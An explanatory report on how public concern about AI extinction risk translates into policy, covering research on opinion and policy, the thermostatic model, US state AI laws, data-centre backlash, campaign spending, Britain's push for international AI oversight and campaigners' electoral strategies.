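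The third position is to accept one party as the cause's champion. A party that adopts a cause gives it money, staff, candidates and a place on the agenda, whereas an idea that nobody opposes is easy to ignore. The party also gives voters a choice. Ellen voted for a candidate who wants AI built as fast as possible, and would have had no reason to reconsider if his opponent had wanted the same. A law passed by one party can also last. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without a single Republican vote. Republicans tried to repeal its main provisions in 2017 and failed in the Senate by one vote, partly because millions of people had come to rely on it for health insurance.

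Partisan laws don't always last, though. In 2022, Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history, again without Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans ended many of its tax credits. A pause on AI looks more like the climate law than the earlier one. It would give no one a benefit they would miss, and companies could resume work the day after its repeal. If extinction risk persists for decades, a pause that depends on one party winning every election offers little protection.

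The choice of strategy also depends on what campaigners want the government to do. Democrats passed the climate law through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but covers only taxes and spending. Under the Senate's usual rules, a law that halted AI development would need 60 of the 100 votes. Many campaigners think a treaty is necessary because an American pause wouldn't bind China. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, by 83 votes to 0. A Republican president had backed it, and the largest American maker of the chemicals it restricted had come to support international limits.

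## When does public concern about AI change policy, and how does policy change concern?

A majority of voters can want a law for years without getting it. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (Kuperman, 2026), an essay urging people who worry about AI to enter electoral politics, gives the example of marijuana. Most Americans have wanted to legalise it since 2013, but federal law still bans it. Kuperman thinks Congress often ignores even popular policies unless its members fear losing their seats. If so, the large majorities who support AI safety rules may achieve little while so few people base their vote on the issue.

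### How far do governments follow public opinion?

In 2003, the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed studies that tested whether public opinion affected policy. They found an effect about three-quarters of the time. It was stronger on issues that mattered more to people, and it remained strong after researchers allowed for the activities of interest groups and political elites. But Burstein later warned, in Faculti's *The Influence of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2022), that the evidence comes mostly from a small and unrepresentative sample of issues. Pollsters tend to ask about subjects that are already in the news.

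*Democracy's Denominator* avoided that problem by starting with hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and then looking for polls about them. It found little or no relationship between opinion and policy, and a negative one on the issues that attracted the most attention. This seems to contradict Burstein, but an issue may stay in the news because the government isn't doing what people want, and leave the news once a law satisfies them. Salience could then help change policy even though the most salient issues at any moment were mostly unresolved.

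In the best-known pessimistic study, published in 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average Americans have "little or no independent influence" on policy, while affluent people and business groups have a lot. Gilens had collected 1,779 possible policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. He estimated support for each among people with low, middle and high incomes, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

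In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, Enns (2026) argues that the data can't support this. People with middle and high incomes mostly want the same policies (the correlation is 0.94), so it is hard to tell which group the government is following. Gilens therefore looked separately at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns shows that splitting the data this way can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each part of the data disappears in the combined data. Here is an example with invented numbers.

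| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the affluent like it more) | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B (the affluent like it more) | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| C (the poor like it more) | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| D (the poor like it more) | 80% | 60% | 30% |

B has 30 points more support than A in both groups, and its chance of adoption is 15 points higher. The same is true of D compared with C. But across all four proposals, support among the poor seems to make no difference. The proposals they like least and most each have a 30% chance of adoption, and the other two average 30%. Support among the affluent does seem to matter, because the chance rises from 15% for the proposal they like least to 45% for the one they like most. The table doesn't show whose support the government is responding to, but a researcher would conclude from it that the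 government listens only to the affluent.

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that this changes the political conclusion much. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (Gelman, 2026), he points out that proposals the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to succeed, both in the table and in the real data. Enns replies that this holds even for proposals that the affluent overwhelmingly oppose, as long as the poor oppose them more. Something else, such as business lobbying, may be why those proposals succeed.

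Both agree that the data don't cover the very rich. Gilens's "affluent" families were at the 90th percentile, which in 2022 meant an income of just over $155,000, about what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. The people who fund AI companies are much richer. In Enns's analysis, the opinion of the public as a whole predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did. That is encouraging for people who want AI rules that the industry opposes, though the proposals studied date from before 2003 and a correlation can't prove that opinion caused the policy.

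Politicians seem to notice what the public pays attention to. *Who Leads?* compared the issues that members of Congress and members of the public discussed on social media. When Republican supporters raised their attention to an issue by 10 percentage points, members of Congress raised theirs by about 3 points over the next 15 days. Politicians' effect on those supporters was only about 1 point. Senators' quick reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation fits this pattern, but senators can discuss an issue without voting on it.

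### Why attention needs a proposal and a willing government

The political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that three streams have to meet before policy changes. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, party control, interest groups and what Kingdon called the national mood. The moments when someone can join the three streams are known as policy windows, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe them as often fleeting.

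Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain why most windows of opportunity close without a change in policy. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to design a solution, so the solution usually has to exist beforehand. Policymakers must also have a motive and an opportunity to choose it.

Coxon's warning was widely read in September 2026, and Sanders and Casar had already announced a bill. But the warning and the bill were not enough without a government willing to act. The president opposed slowing AI down, and the bill did not become law.

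Kingdon's national mood exists when a fairly large share of the country is "thinking along common lines", according to a definition quoted in *National Mood*, which adds that opinion polls don't fully capture it. A representative may judge the mood from angry public meetings. Hundreds of people might come to a meeting about a data centre near their homes, but few would come to one about extinction, even if a poll found as many people in the district who worried about it.

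The framework is better at explaining decisions than at predicting them, because whenever a law passes, someone can say that the streams met. Campaigners can still use it as a checklist, since each stream needs different work and a well-drafted bill can still be useful after public attention falls.

### The thermostat

Policy also changes what people ask for. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat that sends a signal when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. Demand for more policy equals the level people prefer minus the current level:

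R = P* − P.

Suppose the strictness of AI regulation runs from 0 to 100. The public prefers 70 and the current level is 40, so demand for stricter regulation is 30. If a new law raises the level to 60, demand falls to 10, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

People can react only to the level of policy they believe is in force, so the table uses that level. It also adds an incident that makes them want stricter rules.

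| Situation | Preferred level | Believed level | Demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| A law raises the level to 60, and everyone hears about it | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| The same law, followed by an alarming incident | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| The same law, but nobody hears about it | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| A law that sounds strict but changes almost nothing | 70 | 60 | 10 |

Wlezien tested the theory on American surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much or too little. He calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little", then compared changes in net support with changes in the budget from 1977 to 1991. When Congress raised the defence budget by 1%, net support for more defence spending fell by about 2.7 points. A 1% rise in total spending on five social programmes lowered net support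 by only about 0.2 points.

People generally didn't react to the budgets of individual social programmes, except possibly welfare. The model also worked poorly for crime, foreign aid and space. Wlezien thinks this was because people received little information about those budgets. Better-educated people reacted more strongly to social spending, while people at all levels of education reacted similarly to defence spending.

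The defence result rests on only 15 years of data, but Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later found similar reactions in many other areas of spending. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Soroka calls it a mystery that a public that knows so little about policy responds so sensibly to changes in it. People may not need to know much, since someone who hears only that President Reagan has cut social programmes can decide that the cuts have gone far enough.

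Nobody has tested the thermostatic model of public opinion on AI. It predicts that after a well-publicised law, fewer people will say that AI needs more regulation, and perhaps fewer will say that it is developing too fast. Their estimates of extinction risk need not change. Opponents of further rules would probably still present the fall in demand for regulation as proof that the panic was over. Pollsters could check whether concern about the risk had also fallen by asking about both the risk and the rules, before and after the law.

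A law that few people notice would have little effect on demand. If one in five Californians had heard of a law that lifted the level from 40 to 60, average demand in the example would fall only from 30 to 26:

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26.

That would leave campaigners with nearly as much public support for their next bill. A law that only sounds strict is more dangerous for them, because it would satisfy as many people as an effective law without reducing the risk.

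An AI law could also increase concern. Several new state laws require companies to report serious incidents, which may give the public warnings it would otherwise not hear. If those reports alarm people, the amount of regulation they want will rise along with the amount in place, and demand for more may not fall.

### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

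Few voters were probably following the issue closely. Even Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill in the House, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it. The visible opposition came from people with something specific to protect, and concern about extinction played little part in it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors didn't want to lose their states' powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to keep a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Groups that campaign for children's safety online also opposed the ban.

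Opposition to the ban was weaker than it looks from the 99 votes to remove it. Blackburn had negotiated a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, but then withdrew her support. After the compromise collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the ban.

Republican leaders' second attempt to block state AI laws, through the annual defence bill in late 2025, also failed. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, and states kept passing them.

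Public opinion probably helped defeat the ban by making it awkward to defend, but state officials and organised groups were mostly responsible. They also had an advantage that campaigners for a pause lack, because it was the industry's allies who needed Congress to pass something new. Kuperman's *Draft Moskovitz* cites a study by the political scientist Amy McKay in which it took 3.5 lobbyists working for a new proposal to counteract one working against it.

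### California, New York and Illinois

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that could have made AI companies liable for catastrophes. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires them to disclose how they manage such risks. Polls by the AI Policy Institute had found majority support for SB 1047, so a lack of public support doesn't explain the veto.

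More had changed among experts and companies than among voters. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections. SB 53 followed much of that advice. Anthropic endorsed it, so the industry was no longer united. A commenter on Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* wonders whether Newsom cares about extinction or just saw a low-risk compromise between activists and the industry. Either way, public support would have made the compromise safer for him.

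New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The table's information on California comes from the comment under Herd's essay, its information on New York from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and its information on Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

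| Law | Main duties of the largest AI developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks and reports on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

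California's example is a likelier cause of the Illinois law than the AI break-ins that companies disclosed in the same month. Once one state has passed a law and companies have complied with it, legislators elsewhere can copy the text and answer the objection that it would drive the industry away. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its main session at the end of May, so the break-ins probably came too late to affect anything except the governor's decision to sign.

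None of these laws would stop a company from building superintelligence. SB 53 covers risks such as 50 deaths, a billion dollars of damage or a developer losing control of its model, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The laws could pass partly because they required so little. On the thermostat model's scale, they may have moved the current level from 40 to 45.

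### Data centres

Public opinion has had its clearest effect on data centres. The governors changed course in the summer of 2026 after residents had complained for months about electricity bills, water and noise, and while opposition was growing in both parties. No expert report or sudden disaster preceded the change. Local politicians could see who was angry and already had the power to refuse permits, so they had to prepare almost no new policy.

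The federal proposals go much further. According to the same commenter, a bill by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban building or upgrading data centres in the United States until Congress had passed a long list of laws, including protections for workers and a system for reviewing AI models before release, like the one for medicines. The bill would also ban exports of advanced chips to any country without similar policies.

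The export ban may have come from Yudkowsky. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalls that people drafting a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre in another country, and they later added a provision on exports. He doesn't name the bill, but his description matches this one. If it is the same bill, public anger made it possible, and someone worried about extinction influenced its details.

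Ocasio-Cortez rarely treats AI as a threat to humanity. She has called it a bubble, and the commenter describes her as dismissive of the technology and more worried about deepfakes and the power of billionaires. A politician can therefore propose something close to a pause without believing in the risk that led others to want one. Her reasons could matter later, because if Congress passed the worker protections and electricity prices fell, she might see no need to keep the ban, while Yudkowsky would still want it.

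### Campaign money and the midterms

In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI regulation. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

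*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's appeal for donations, argues that the companies wanted to show other politicians that standing up for AI regulation is "political suicide". This kind of threat can work even if the targeted candidate wins. A state senator who reads that an industry fund is spending millions against Bores may decide to sponsor a bill on something else, and records of proposed legislation won't include the AI bill she decided not to write.

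The ads suggest that pro-industry strategists didn't expect voters to reward opposition to AI rules. One ad attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company whose products immigration agents use. If opposing the RAISE Act had been popular, the fund could have campaigned on that instead.

Very few voters still considered AI a top issue before the November 2026 midterms. Data centres probably mattered more to voters, especially in districts where companies wanted to build them. Researchers can't conclude that AI decided a race just because a candidate who talked about it won or lost, since voters were also choosing on prices, immigration and Trump. They would need to compare similar districts with and without AI-related campaign spending, or ask voters whether they knew where the candidates stood on AI.

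Politicians also use polls to persuade one another. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* (Sanders, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal in April, cites a Quinnipiac poll to support its call for action. Only 5% of Americans in the poll thought that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. A poll can influence a debate in this way even if none of its respondents would change their vote.

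### A prime minister and an AI company respond

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

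*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, after reaching them mostly through cold emails. By February, 112 of them supported its campaign, which openly mentions extinction and superintelligence and calls for binding regulation. Those 112 are fewer than one in ten members of the two houses of Parliament, but their support shows that many legislators will back such a campaign before voters demand it. Britons then became more worried in September. The lobbying, the American warnings and the rise in public concern all came before Burnham's speech, so we can't tell from the timing how much each influenced it.

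The speech committed Britain to negotiating, which is much easier than regulating. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first. That order is reasonable, since a British law would barely affect American or Chinese companies. Negotiating first also lets the government respond to public concern for a year or more without imposing any new requirements.

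On the same day as Burnham's speech, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

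Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but criticised the measure. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could stay below the limit while making their models more capable through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

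Altman and Brockman may have been reacting to the public, to their own employees' July letter, or to what they had seen their models do. They may also prefer limits they help write to limits Congress writes. Brockman had helped finance the launch of a fund that opposes strict regulation, which is a reason for suspicion, though he may have changed his mind. The proposal will be more credible if it ever delays a model that OpenAI could otherwise have released.

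### How campaigners hope to use public concern

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* predicts that public dislike will work through many small frictions. Employees are more likely to expose a company if they expect the public to thank them, and newspapers print more criticism when readers want it. Public pressure can also lead companies to offer lip service, and even an insincere promise gives activists something to quote. ExxonMobil, for example, published reports on climate risk in 2018 after years of pressure from investors. Governments can add friction too, as San Francisco and Boston did with their bans on facial recognition.

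According to the essay, public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, and this favours safety. The removal of the ban on state AI laws and the backlash against data centres both support the first claim. The claim that this favours safety is more doubtful, because a company needs a permit to build a data centre but usually needs nobody's permission to train a more powerful model in an existing one. A pause would require Congress to take new action, which the public is less able to bring about, and that would favour the companies.

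Yudkowsky thinks frictions can't prevent extinction. He argues that if campaigners shut down 5% of AI research, they would slightly delay everyone's death, not reduce deaths by 5%. He therefore wants a treaty requiring countries to gather the specialised chips that AI needs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. His argument depends on his belief that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who thinks researchers might learn to control it with more time would value even a short delay.

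In a reply to Yudkowsky, Kuperman asks how such a treaty could come about without a political movement behind it. Politicians know less about AI than researchers do, and the researchers disagree. The industry also spends heavily on elections whether or not its opponents do. Kuperman concludes that advocates should put less effort into persuading politicians and more into electing different ones. *Draft Moskovitz* proposes that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work, run for president. Even if he lost, he could draw attention to the issue and bargain with the eventual nominee.

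A commenter objected that lobbying would be the better choice if, to use made-up numbers, it had a 10% chance of persuading the likely winner to accept a treaty, while backing an outsider had a 1% chance of electing someone who certainly would. Kuperman answered that campaigners can do both, and that politicians won't take lobbying seriously until they see candidates winning votes on AI. ControlAI's experience in Britain counts against the second claim, though its supporters in Parliament have not yet passed a law.

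Herd also wants to concentrate on the presidency, but would persuade existing candidates as well as look for new ones. He expects both nominees in the 2028 general election to sound cautious about AI because the public is. Voters' real choice between sincere and insincere caution would therefore come in the primaries, when both parties' nominations will be open. A president can also act without Congress. *Draft Moskovitz* mentions emergency economic powers that could block chip exports, and the Defense Production Act, which could force companies to disclose more about their models.

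*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* puts more faith in a mass movement, arguing that one made a conservative president pass the Civil Rights Act. Lyndon Johnson was not a conservative, but the movement did put pressure on him. *Draft Moskovitz* draws the opposite lesson from the same history, that a movement could be too slow if superintelligence may arrive within a few years. The civil rights movement needed about ten years to get from the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation to the Civil Rights Act, and American women campaigned for the vote for more than seventy.

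### The reply that AI decides few votes

One reader objected to Herd's plan in the comments, citing a poll in which about a third of voters named the economy as their most important issue, 7% named immigration, 4% named foreign policy, and AI did not appear. Asked which party they agreed with on AI, 51% chose neither or didn't care, compared with around 20% on immigration, crime, the environment and abortion. The reader thinks every successful politician has met many groups convinced that their own cause matters most and has learned to ignore them.

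Herd accepts that few voters now name AI as their top concern. But voters' top concerns are so scattered that it would not take many more people naming AI for it to match immigration in that poll. He thinks this would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire, and that candidates who keep repeating a concern tend to start believing it. He also expects visible job losses or hacking to quickly increase the number of voters who name AI, though he concedes this may not happen before the primaries.

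A small group of voters can affect an election if most of them prefer the same candidate. Suppose 2% of voters choose between two candidates based only on AI, and three quarters of them prefer the stricter one. She gains 1.5% of the vote from them and her opponent gains 0.5%, so AI adds one percentage point to her margin. That would decide only a very close race. In a primary with few voters and several similar candidates, the same number of these voters could make up a larger share of the electorate.

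Her opponent can also easily remove the advantage by promising safety standards, which most voters prefer to a ban. Ellen, who dislikes AI but votes on grocery prices, would hear both candidates promise to keep AI safe and go back to comparing them on grocery prices. To make her vote count for stricter rules, campaigners would have to tell her how each candidate had voted on an AI bill and find out whether that changed her choice.
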